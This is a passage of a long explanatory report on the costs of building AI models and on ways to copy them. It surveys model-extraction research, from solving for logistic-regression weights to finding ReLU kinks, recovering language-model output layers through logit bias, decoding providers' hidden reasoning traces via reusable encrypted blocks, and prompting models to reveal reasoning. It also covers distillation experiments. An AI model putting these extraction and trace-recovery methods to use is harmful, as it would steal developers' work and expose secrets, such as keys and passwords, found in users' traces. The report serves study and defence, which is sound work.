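| Inference compute | 12% | 3% | 28% |
| Staff | 15% | 23% | 30%, including other costs |
| Other | 27% | 15% | |
| Total expenses | $314 million | $312 million | $9.7 billion |

The two Chinese companies spent $48 million and $72 million on staff, between a third and two-fifths of what they spent on R&D compute. Anthropic's 30% is $2.9 billion, but its filing suggests that this figure is too low. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $4.585 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025, so total costs were $12.6 billion. Subtracting $7.3 billion for compute and $1.5 billion for a legal settlement leaves $3.8 billion for staff and everything else.

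For the first half of 2026, the same method gives total costs of $17.0 billion, of which $8.0 billion was not for computation. About $3 billion of that went on marketing and on fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude. The remaining $5 billion or so is an upper limit on staff pay, since it also covers all other costs, such as offices and lawyers. The company had about 5,300 employees by September, according to thezvi.

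OpenAI's accounts don't show pay separately either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's staff cost about $1 billion from August to December 2025, based on employee numbers, reports about share awards, and the salaries that US employers declare in visa applications. It estimates that inference cost $4 billion over the same months.

Someone who steals a model still has to pay some of these wages, because running a large model for many users takes engineers. A company that trains its own model on the answers of another company's model needs more engineers, because it also has to prepare the data, run the training and test the result.

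Spending on data is much harder to find because none of the breakdowns lists it separately. They count the cost of generating synthetic data as R&D compute, and they count licence fees and payments to people who write or label examples under other expenses.

The $1.5 billion settlement is the only large sum in these accounts clearly connected with data. Anthropic agreed to pay it in 2025 to end Bartz v. Anthropic, a lawsuit in which authors accused the company of downloading pirated copies of their books. The payment settled a claim about how Anthropic obtained the books, so it isn't a market price for training data, but it equaled a fifth of what the company spent on computation that year.

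### Does inference stay expensive?

Total spending on inference has risen quickly, but that doesn't mean a given task has become more expensive. Toby Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how the cost of each use will change.

Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but longer outputs cost more every time the model is used. Ord expects the gains from scaling up reinforcement learning to approach their limits. Developers would then have to improve their models mostly by letting them write for longer, which gives a model more time but doesn't make each step cleverer. He concludes that users face a lasting cost and that the growth in computation behind recent progress will have much less effect. He also examined how the cost of running the best models on METR's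 tasks changed as those models became able to handle longer ones. METR is an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete.

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that more users don't reduce the cost of each use. But it doubts that the cost will stay high, because the price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly. Ord's comparison covers only models that were the best available when they came out, so it doesn't show what the same task would cost a year later.

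The reply gives several reasons for the fall in price:

- Better training, including distillation from larger models, lets a smaller model match an older and larger one.
- Better software reduces the cost of each token, for example by compressing the KV cache.
- Models can learn to reason in fewer tokens, as Claude Sonnet 4 did compared with Claude Sonnet 3.7.
- Each generation of chips lowers the cost of a FLOP.

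Its main example compares o4-mini and GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath. GPT-5.2 needed about a ninth as many tokens for the same score, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold in a year. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that costs fall "very roughly" 5 to 10 times per year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years.

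The estimate is less reliable than the accounts. Epoch AI points out that small distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle in other work, so part of the fall may come from how researchers measure capability. Models below a certain size may also be unable to do complex tasks, however well they are trained. Epoch AI's earlier data on inference prices did not account for reasoning models, the kind at issue here.

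Price cuts at the top of the market are consistent with a fall in inference costs. In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that its Opus 5.5 model cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cost about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical workloads, according to Tom's Hardware. The company attributed both reductions to lower prices and better efficiency, and said its profit margins had not fallen. These are Anthropic's own comparisons, and customers' savings would depend on their workloads.

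Much of the dispute can be resolved by specifying who is paying and for what. A bank that uses a model to sort the same kind of letter every year will see its costs fall as Epoch AI describes. Ord is right about a laboratory that always gives the newest model the hardest problem it can handle, which will keep paying the high initial price because it moves on to a harder problem before the old one gets cheap. Even then, the cost may be acceptable if people would charge more for the same work, a point the reply credits to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The remaining disagreement is about how far reinforcement learning can still improve models. Epoch AI's evidence includes a newer training method whose gains rose more than twice as steeply as an older method's, but in experiments far smaller than OpenAI's.

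Someone who holds a stolen copy gets only part of the benefit of falling prices. Cheaper chips and better software reduce the cost of running the copied weights, but the savings from smaller models and shorter reasoning require new weights, which the thief would have to train or steal. If Epoch AI's estimate holds, the owner and its rivals can offer the same capability for a fifth or a tenth of the price within a year. The stolen model then loses much of its commercial value, although it can still be used to do just as much harm.

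### One answer and all answers

At $2 per GPU-hour, a 500-token answer from DeepSeek's models cost about a fortieth of a US cent in February 2025, including the computation needed to read the question. DeepSeek published data for one day that month, when its traffic cost about $87,000 to serve at that rate and its models generated enough text for 336 million such answers. The $5.6 million for V3's final training run would pay for about 21 billion of them.

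With that much traffic, DeepSeek's spending on inference would match the cost of the final training run in about two months. If training also includes research, for a rough total of $25 million to $58 million, it would take between nine months and nearly two years. Whether inference costs more than training therefore depends on how long a model stays popular and whether research counts as part of training.

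The same holds for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4 billion on inference from August to December 2025, for free and paying users of all its models. That is eight times what OpenAI spent on final runs in all of 2024. Final runs probably cost more in 2025, but if they took 9.6% of the $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for R&D, they came to about $1 billion, a quarter of the inference bill for those five months. Total R&D spending, however, was more than twice the cost of revenue for the year. Someone who had stolen OpenAI's weights that August would have avoided the cost of the final runs and the research, but would still have needed $4 billion to serve the same users through December at the same cost.

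## Recovering a model's hidden parts from its answers

A provider calculates every answer from the weights, so an outsider who chooses queries well can sometimes work out the weights from the answers. In 1994, the mathematician Charles Fefferman proved that for one classic type of neural network, the outputs determine the design and all the weights, apart from differences that never affect an answer. His theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the outputs, as Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues note in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023). Later researchers have mostly studied how many queries and how much calculation an attacker needs in practice.

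### What counts as a copy

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, sort copies by how closely they match the original. An exact copy has the same weights, and for many kinds of network nobody can obtain one from answers alone. In the common type that the paper studies, doubling every weight that leads into a neuron (one of the network's small calculating units) and halving every weight that leads out of it leaves all the answers unchanged, so an attacker cannot tell from the answers which version the provider uses. The best an attacker can get is a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same answer as the original to every possible input.

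A high-fidelity copy agrees with the original on most inputs of some chosen kind and repeats the original's mistakes. A copy can also be as accurate as the original but make different mistakes. Accuracy is enough for a company that wants a competing product, but fidelity is necessary for a spammer who tests messages on a copy of a spam filter before sending them.

A copy trained on the original's answers can be highly accurate, but it isn't functionally equivalent to the original. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with a classifier for small pictures of clothing. They trained copies on its answers, using the same training data, random starting weights and order of examples as the original. The only remaining difference was slight variation in GPU arithmetic. The copies still agreed with the original on only 93.7% of ordinary test pictures and 65.7% of random noise. An attacker who wants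 a closer match has to calculate the weights directly.

### Solving equations for a simple model

The calculation is easy for a logistic regression, a basic model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a lender uses one to estimate the probability that a customer will repay a loan. It takes two inputs, income (x₁) and debt (x₂), both scaled so that zero is average. The model calculates a score, t = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and converts it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−t). The attacker wants the weights, w₁ and w₂, and the constant b, called the bias.

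The conversion also works in reverse, since t = ln(p/(1 − p)). Every answer therefore gives the attacker one equation.

| Query (income, debt) | Answer | Score | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 1 | w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.27 | −1 | w₂ = −1 |

After three queries, the attacker can calculate the lender's answer for any customer. Rounding limits the precision a little, because an answer of 0.73 could come from any w₁ between about 0.97 and 1.02.

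Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that a logistic model with d inputs can be recovered with d + 1 queries. They needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to recover models trained on a range of public data sets. At the prices Google then charged, an attack would have cost less than $0.10. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training, so a model trained on a billion records is as cheap to copy as one trained on a thousand.

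The researchers also tested two live services, Amazon's and BigML's, using models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon, they needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a model that recognises handwritten digits. The services made this easier by returning very precise probabilities. When a service returned only the most likely category, the attacks still worked but needed up to 100 times more queries.

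Small neural networks took more effort because their equations can't be solved directly. The attacker has to search for weights that fit the answers, much as in training. For a network with 2,225 unknowns, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test cases.

### Finding weights at the kinks of a network

For a larger network, the attacker can use its geometry instead of searching. In many networks, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. As an input changes steadily, the network's output follows a straight line until some neuron switches on or off, where the line bends.

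Suppose one neuron calculates 2x − y − 4, and the network multiplies the result by 3. While the neuron is off, x and y have no effect through it. Once it is on, raising x by 1 raises the output by 6, and raising y by 1 lowers it by 3. An attacker who measures the slopes on both sides of the bend, where the neuron switches on, sees them change by 6 and −3, so the neuron's two weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The position of the bend gives the constant on the same scale. The attacker cannot tell whether the weights are 2 and −1 with a multiplier of 3, or 4 and −2 with a multiplier of 1.5, but both versions give the same answers.

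To find the bends, the attacker picks two inputs and compares the slopes of the model's output at either end of the line between them. If the slopes differ, at least one bend lies in between, and the attacker can locate one by repeatedly narrowing the interval. Once the attacker has the whole first layer, they can calculate its output and attack the second layer in the same way.

The bend doesn't show which side of it the neuron is active on. A neuron that calculates −2x + y + 4 bends in the same place and by the same amount, and other neurons could account for the rest of the difference, so each neuron's sign is unknown. Trying every combination of signs for a layer of 256 neurons would take 2^256 attempts, which no computer could complete.

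Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compared the problem to breaking a cipher. The weights are like a secret key, and the attacker chooses inputs and studies the outputs. Cryptographers spent decades designing ciphers to resist such attacks, whereas developers design neural networks to be accurate. The researchers recovered a network of about 100,000 weights with roughly 3 million queries in under an hour. The copy's answers differed from the original's by at most 2^−25, or about 0.00000003. But they still had to guess the signs, which limited them to networks with at most three hidden layers, and to narrow ones beyond the first layer. (The hidden layers are those between the input and the final calculation.)

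Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a much faster way to get the signs. They change the input slightly in a direction that affects one neuron much more than the others. The neuron passes the change on to the output if it is active and blocks it otherwise. By repeating this at about 200 points per neuron, they recovered the signs for an image network with 1.2 million weights in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

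That experiment assumed that the attacker already had the sizes of the 1.2 million weights, as Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues point out in *Navigating the Deep* (2025), so it was not a complete extraction. The existing method for finding the sizes failed beyond the third layer. Liu and colleagues fixed several of its faults, such as counting bends from deeper layers as bends in the layer under attack, and carried out the first complete attack whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the network.

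| Attack | Network | Queries | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 100,000 weights, one hidden layer | 3 million | A nearly perfect copy |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 1.2 million weights, eight hidden layers | Not a complete attack | The signs only |
| Liu and colleagues | 6,800 weights, eight hidden layers | 300 million | 99.7% of the weights that affect the output |

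Even with 99.7% of those weights, Liu and colleagues' copy closely matched the original on only about 75% of inputs. A single missing weight in a late layer can affect many answers. In a version with 16 neurons per layer instead of eight, the attack failed at the seventh layer because rounding errors had built up.

All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the network's design, can enter any numbers as input, and sees the raw output at 64-bit precision. Other researchers are trying to remove these assumptions. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) attacks networks that return only a category. The attack got as far as the fourth layer of one network, but Liu and colleagues argue that this layer was unusually easy. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito,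 Miura and Todo, 2025) questions whether the attack is as fast as claimed. In September 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* continued the work on networks that return only a category, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* addressed attackers who don't know the design.

### Networks that are hard to copy

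Some networks are impossible to copy with any realistic number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues describe a network that returns zero for all but a tiny, hidden set of inputs. An attacker who hasn't found any of those inputs cannot know what the network returns for them. If the set depends on ten pixels with 256 possible values each, finding it can take about 256^10, or 10^24, queries. The network needs to be only 30 neurons wide.

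They also show that, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient method can always tell whether two networks give the same answers to every input, even with access to both networks' weights. Other researchers had already proved that the number of examples needed to learn a deep network with random weights grows exponentially with its depth for a broad class of learning methods, including ordinary training.

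These proofs concern the worst case or random weights, so they don't protect the networks that companies train. But they mean that no attack can work on every network. A commercial model could also contain a few such locks, like a special response to a secret phrase, which an otherwise excellent copy would lack.

Providers cannot always spot attackers by looking for unusual patterns in their queries. Ari Karchmer (2022) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* that, for models as simple as small decision trees, an attacker can disguise the queries so that no efficient defence of this kind stops the attack and still lets honest customers use the model freely. The proof uses a standard cryptographic assumption that a certain problem involving noisy equations is hard to solve. It covers only defences that judge the queries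 themselves, so a provider can still check customers' identities or limit how many queries each one can make.

### Inside a language model

Most modern language models use smooth curves in place of ReLU, so they have no kinks. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that such a change would defeat their attack. Researchers have since turned to curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) uses it to look for the directions to which the first layer of a feed-forward block responds. These blocks alternate with attention in a transformer.

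Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, went further with the type of block that many current models use. Each unit in such a block calculates two weighted sums of its input, g and u. It passes g through a smooth curve and multiplies the result by u. For the most common curve, the product is

gu/2 + g·tanh(g/2)·u/2.

If the attacker reverses the sign of every input, g and u both change sign, so the first term stays the same and the second changes sign. Adding the answers to the original and reversed inputs isolates the first term, and subtracting them isolates the second. The second term doesn't depend on the sign of g's weights, so the attacker can use it to find their size and then use the first term to find their sign. The attacker gets initial guesses for the weights' directions from the curvature of the output.

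The researchers tested the method on blocks from three families of open-weight models (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) so they could check the results against the real weights. When the blocks calculated with high precision, the copies' typical errors were far below 1%. In the number formats that working models use, typical errors were 0.3% to 4.6%, and none of the copies reproduced every stored weight.

A customer couldn't do this through an API. Shi and Fu fed numbers directly into one block and read its output, but a customer's text passes through many other calculations before it reaches that block, and the block's output passes through more before it becomes an answer. They say that working out one block's behaviour from the model's final output is an unsolved problem. Attention also needs its own methods, which theorists have begun to develop in papers such as *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention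 with Queries* (2026).

### Why output scores reveal the last layer

The last layer is an exception because the only step after it is converting scores into probabilities. Its input is a list of d numbers representing the text so far, where d is the model's width. The layer multiplies this list by a table with one row per token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while d is only a few thousand.

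Suppose a toy model has three tokens and a width of 1, and its last table contains the numbers 1, 2 and −1. If the text so far produces the number 3, the scores are 3, 6 and −3. If another text produces 5, the scores are 5, 10 and −5. Every list of scores the model can produce is a multiple of the first list. With a width of 2, two lists might not be multiples of each other, but any third list would then be a combination of them, such as twice the first plus half the second.

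The rank is the number of independent lists. An attacker collects lists of scores for different prompts and checks whether each new one is a combination of the earlier ones. In a model with a width of 4,096, at most 4,096 lists can be independent. The attacker can therefore find the width by seeing where the rank stops growing, although rounding slightly blurs this limit in practice.

The attacker can also recover the last table from the same lists, but with one ambiguity. Multiplying the table by an invertible grid of numbers and adjusting the layer before it to cancel the change would leave every score the same. In the toy model, the attacker learns that the table's numbers are in the proportion 1 : 2 : −1, but not whether they are 1, 2, −1 or 10, 20, −10.

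*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) used this method on OpenAI's commercial models. The API showed the probabilities of only a few top tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the score of any token. The researchers raised each token's score enough to bring it into the visible list, then worked out its original score. They recovered the last tables of two small models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of the more widely used GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last table would cost less than $2,000. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

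The attack was the first to calculate exact weights of a commercial language model from its answers, but it recovered only the last layer, which is a small part of a large model. In DeepSeek-V3, which has a width of about 7,000 and a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, that layer contains roughly 0.9 billion weights, or 0.14% of the total. It cannot generate text without the earlier layers. Knowing the width is still commercially useful because it helps a competitor estimate the model's size.

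*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves that an attacker can efficiently learn to imitate certain language models by asking for continuations of chosen beginnings. The proof applies if a table of the model's probabilities, with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation, has low rank. Some older language models, such as hidden Markov models, meet this condition, but the theorem doesn't establish that large commercial models do. The attacker would get a program that produces similar text, but not the original weights.

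### Measuring the machine

An attacker who can measure the hardware running a model can learn about the model without relying on its answers. A chip's power use varies slightly with the numbers it multiplies. Jagielski and colleagues describe work from 2019 in which other researchers monitored a microprocessor's power use and recovered networks of almost any depth. Carlini and colleagues mention attacks that reveal details of a network's design through a processor's cache, the small memory it uses for recent data. They add that copies obtained by such measurements are less precise than their own.

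These methods need access to the chip or to a program running beside the model on the same machine. They are a realistic threat to a camera or a car that someone can take apart, but a customer of a large language model has no such access to the provider's servers. Batching would also make it harder to match a measurement to one query. An employee or an intruder in the data centre could get closer to the servers, but someone with that much access might find it easier to copy the model file.

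Models that run on phones are more exposed because their weights are already on the customer's device. *Mind Your Weights* (2021), a study by Sun and colleagues of nearly 47,000 Android apps, found that 41% of the apps with machine-learning models left them unprotected, so anyone could take them out of the app package. The researchers also extracted models from 66% of the apps that did protect them. This was usually possible because an app has to decrypt its model in memory before using it. These were small models for jobs such as recognising faces or reading bank cards.

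Some privacy systems make a similar attack possible on language models. They divide the calculation between the customer and the provider so that the provider never sees the customer's text. In some designs, the customer's computer handles intermediate results, which the provider shuffles to hide the weights. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) presents an attack that recovers the weights despite the shuffling, apart from differences that don't affect the answers. An ordinary API doesn't give customers these intermediate results.

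### Recovering hidden reasoning

Providers also hide their models' reasoning traces, partly because a competitor could use them to train a student model. In July 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered hidden traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, as they report in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*.

To avoid keeping the traces on their own servers, the providers sent each one to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer's software sent it back with the next request. The weakness was that the providers accepted these encrypted blocks outside the conversation that had produced them, even from a different customer and often with a different model. The researchers used this to obtain the text without breaking the encryption. At standard prices, decoding 10,000 long traces would have cost about $720, or seven cents each.

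The researchers had no original text to compare with the recovered traces, so they checked the length. Providers charge for hidden reasoning and therefore report how many tokens it contains. For 120 programming problems, the researchers compared the number of tokens in each recovered trace with the provider's figure. The two were close for most problems, across all the models they tested. A summary or an invented explanation would probably have had a different length, so this is good evidence that they had recovered most of the text. They acknowledge that it doesn't prove every word was right.

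Secrets in publicly shared logs are further evidence that the text was real. Programmers often publish records of their sessions with AI coding tools, including the encrypted blocks, which they cannot read. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions and decoded 315,320 blocks. About 5% of the sessions contained at least one sensitive item. Sensitive items from real users, rather than from test runs with invented people, included 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

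Most of these items also appeared in the visible part of the session, but 64 of the 704 found in genuine sessions did not. Some users may have deleted the visible copy before publishing, without knowing that the encrypted block contained another. Asking the tool to remove private information was a common cause of leaks, because the model listed the items in its hidden reasoning while working out what to delete.

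All three providers acknowledged the researchers' report, and afterwards the same attacks no longer worked. Another researcher, Green, had reported in May 2026 that the blocks could be reused, but says the providers did not accept that this had any security implications. Panfilov and colleagues recommend tying each block to the customer and conversation it came from, or storing the traces on the provider's servers.

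Fixing the storage doesn't stop a model from revealing its reasoning in the visible answer. Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, tried to make models do this using only prompts. They used open-weight Qwen models so they could compare the revealed text with the real trace. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how much wording two texts share in the same order, the best prompts scored 0.48, compared with 0.13 for a plain request to repeat the reasoning. But the prompts also changed how the model reasoned. Compared with the trace the model wrote under normal conditions, the revealed text scored only 0.29. The researchers did not test closed models because the providers' terms forbid it, so the results don't show how well commercial defences work.

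### The distance to a full copy

Nobody has publicly shown a way to recover all the weights of a large language model through an ordinary API. Researchers have obtained exact weights from commercial language models, but only from the last layer. They have also recovered hidden reasoning, which is text that the model wrote. That text may help to train another model, but it contains no weights.

The number of queries alone would be a serious obstacle. Carlini and colleagues needed about 30 queries per weight for a network with one hidden layer. At that rate, a model with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights would take 20 trillion queries. If each query produced one token, that would equal four months of output from DeepSeek's service at its February 2025 rate. Liu and colleagues needed about 44,000 queries per weight for networks with eight hidden layers, which would raise the total to almost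 five centuries of output. These figures are a rough guide, since a better method could need fewer queries, and an API that returned many scores at once would reveal more with each answer. But both attacks relied on 64-bit outputs and freely chosen numerical inputs, whereas a chatbot accepts and returns tokens.

An attacker would also need a way to isolate each block from the rest of the model, a method for recovering attention layers that works at full scale, and enough precision to stop errors from growing over dozens of layers. No one has proved that these problems can't be solved, and attacks on small networks have improved considerably since 2020. But for now, anyone able to collect trillions of answers from a leading model would gain more by using them to train another model.

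## Experiments in training one model on another's answers

Companies began training one model on another's outputs to make their own models cheaper to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean called the technique distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their large models, or groups of models whose predictions they averaged, were accurate but too expensive to offer to many users, so they wanted a small model that would give much the same answers.

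### Learning from the teacher's full probabilities

In ordinary training, a classifier learns only the correct answer for each picture, such as "BMW". A trained teacher model also gives a probability to every wrong answer. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a teacher is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A student model trained on these probabilities can learn which things resemble each other. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out that if the teacher gives several answers a high probability, the picture probably lies near the boundary between them.

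The small probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore enlarged them by dividing every score by a number T, called the temperature, before converting the scores into probabilities:

q_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score for answer i. Suppose the teacher's scores are 6 for BMW, 3 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 3, they are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student gets a much clearer signal about the wrong answers.

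The student's loss has two parts:

L = a · T² · (−Σ_i p_i ln q_i) + (1 − a) · (−ln q_c)

In the first part, p_i and q_i are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the higher temperature, and the sum is smallest when the two sets match. In the second part, q_c is the student's probability for the correct answer at a temperature of 1, which gives the ordinary training loss. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with most of the weight on the first. The slopes of the first part shrink in proportion to 1/T², so multiplying by T² keeps changes of temperature from also changing the balance.

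On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained on the probabilities that the large one gave to each digit. In another version, the researchers removed every 3 from the pictures used to train the small network. After they corrected one number that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It must have learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for pictures of other digits.

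Full probabilities also reduce the amount of data a student needs. A speech model with 85 million weights identified 58.9% of short sound segments correctly after training on the full data set. With 3% of the data, it reached 44.5% using the correct labels and 57.0% using the probabilities of a teacher trained on all the data.

### Learning from text alone

An API usually returns only text, perhaps with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, so a copier can't calculate the first part of this loss. Instead, the copier trains the student to predict each token the teacher wrote, exactly as in pre-training.

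*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on a teacher's text is a noisy version of training on its full probabilities. If the teacher writes at its normal temperature, it produces each token as often as that token's probability implies, so on average the text changes the student's weights in the same direction as the full probabilities would. The copier needs more examples, however. Suppose the name generator follows "em" with another "m" 60% of the time. Someone who can see the probabilities learns this from one query, but someone who sees only finished names needs about 100 that begin with "em" to estimate the figure to within roughly five percentage points.

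A worked answer still gives the student much more information than a mark does. In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. The student has to work out how much more she needs. If a program marks the answer right or wrong, the mark provides at most one bit of information. If the student succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a mark provides only about 0.01 bits on average, because it is nearly always "wrong". It also doesn't show which step failed. A worked answer contains every step: $50 saved, $15 and $30 in gifts, $95 in total, $5 still needed. The training program can adjust the student at each token. Javaheri and colleagues cite estimates of tens to thousands of bits per example for this kind of training.

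Lu and colleagues trained versions of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on different kinds of text drawn from the outputs of larger Qwen models. On average across tests in mathematics and programming, versions trained on reasoning traces that the larger models had revealed scored 2.09 times as high as those trained on final answers alone, and 1.25 times as high as those trained on summaries.

### Early copies of ChatGPT

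Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, distilled a commercial model for less than $600. They trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 examples generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In a preliminary test on single requests, Alpaca behaved much like OpenAI's model. A project like this needs a strong pre-trained model and good examples, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre that published Alpaca. The $600 did not include the largest expense, pre-training LLaMA, which Meta had already paid for.

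Other groups made similar models, and the developers of one, Vicuna, said it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

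Tests with known answers gave a very different result. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Student | No imitation | Trained on broad ChatGPT conversations | Trained on 6,000 similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Broad imitation made the students worse at factual questions. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, plain LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, a student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 83% of the time when asked again. Asked to compare two learning algorithms, the best student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, like ChatGPT, but its explanation was completely wrong. Crowd workers who didn't know the subject could easily miss such errors.

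Starting with a larger model improved the students' test scores, but adding more conversations barely did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that most of a model's ability comes from pre-training, and that a little further training mainly helps it use what it has already learned. They expected that copying ChatGPT across a broad range of tasks would require a data set closer in size to the one used for pre-training.

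The last column of the table suggests that a narrow skill is much easier to copy. With 6,000 targeted examples, the larger student closed almost two-thirds of its gap to ChatGPT. The researchers also warned that if two groups have equally good pre-trained models, one can easily copy the other's behaviour. They tested only simple imitation and acknowledged that reinforcement learning guided by the commercial model might do better.

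### Larger gains from reasoning traces

Two years later, students trained on reasoning traces made much larger gains. For its report on R1, DeepSeek trained six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1, without using reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, against 79.8% for the much larger R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same 32-billion-weight starting model with large-scale reinforcement learning and none of R1's examples, the model scored 47.0%.

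In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. They chose the questions for quality, difficulty and variety from a pool of 59,000. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before this training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer. A model trained on the whole pool solved 16, and one trained on 1,000 questions chosen at random solved 11. With only 30 problems, small differences could be chance, but the gain from 8 to 15 is large.

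Both experiments measured mathematical reasoning, so neither shows that a student learned to do everything its teacher could. The students were also already strong models before they were trained on the teachers' answers.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

*Distillation Scaling Laws* compares distillation with ordinary training when the student starts from random weights. The researchers trained models of many sizes and fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the quality of its teacher.

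If the teacher already exists, or will be used to train many students, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training with the same computation, up to an amount of computation that rises with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does at least as well. A developer who would have to train a teacher for only one student usually does better to spend all the computation on training the student directly. If the student takes 1 unit of computation and the teacher takes 20, the alternative to distillation is 21 units of ordinary training for a developer who has to train both, but only about 1 unit for a developer who already has access to a teacher.

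In unauthorised distillation, the copier is in the more favourable position because another company has already trained the teacher, and the copier pays only for the answers. But the formula doesn't show how much the copier gains, because the researchers used the teacher's full probabilities rather than text, and a copier normally starts with a pre-trained student.

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student, since a small model may be unable to match a much stronger one. Javaheri and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers from different teachers. With their usual teacher, a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model trained with reinforcement learning, the student averaged 80.1% on three mathematics tests. With the newer Qwen3-14B as the teacher, it averaged only 54.4%, below the 70.0% it had scored before distillation. However, the tests limited answers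 to 2,048 tokens, which may have lowered the score of a student that had learned to write at length.

### Why the later results differ from the 2023 result

The most important difference may be the student model. LLaMA 13B, the largest student in the 2023 study, was pre-trained on about 1 trillion tokens, while s1's student, Qwen2.5-32B, was pre-trained on up to 18 trillion. By the 6ND rule, Qwen's pre-training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 45 times as much as LLaMA's and slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's. The s1 training used about seven GPU-hours. Even if those GPUs had run at full speed throughout, Qwen's pre-training would have taken more than 100,000 times as much computation. Someone had to pay for that pre-training before s1's $14 training run could produce a strong model.

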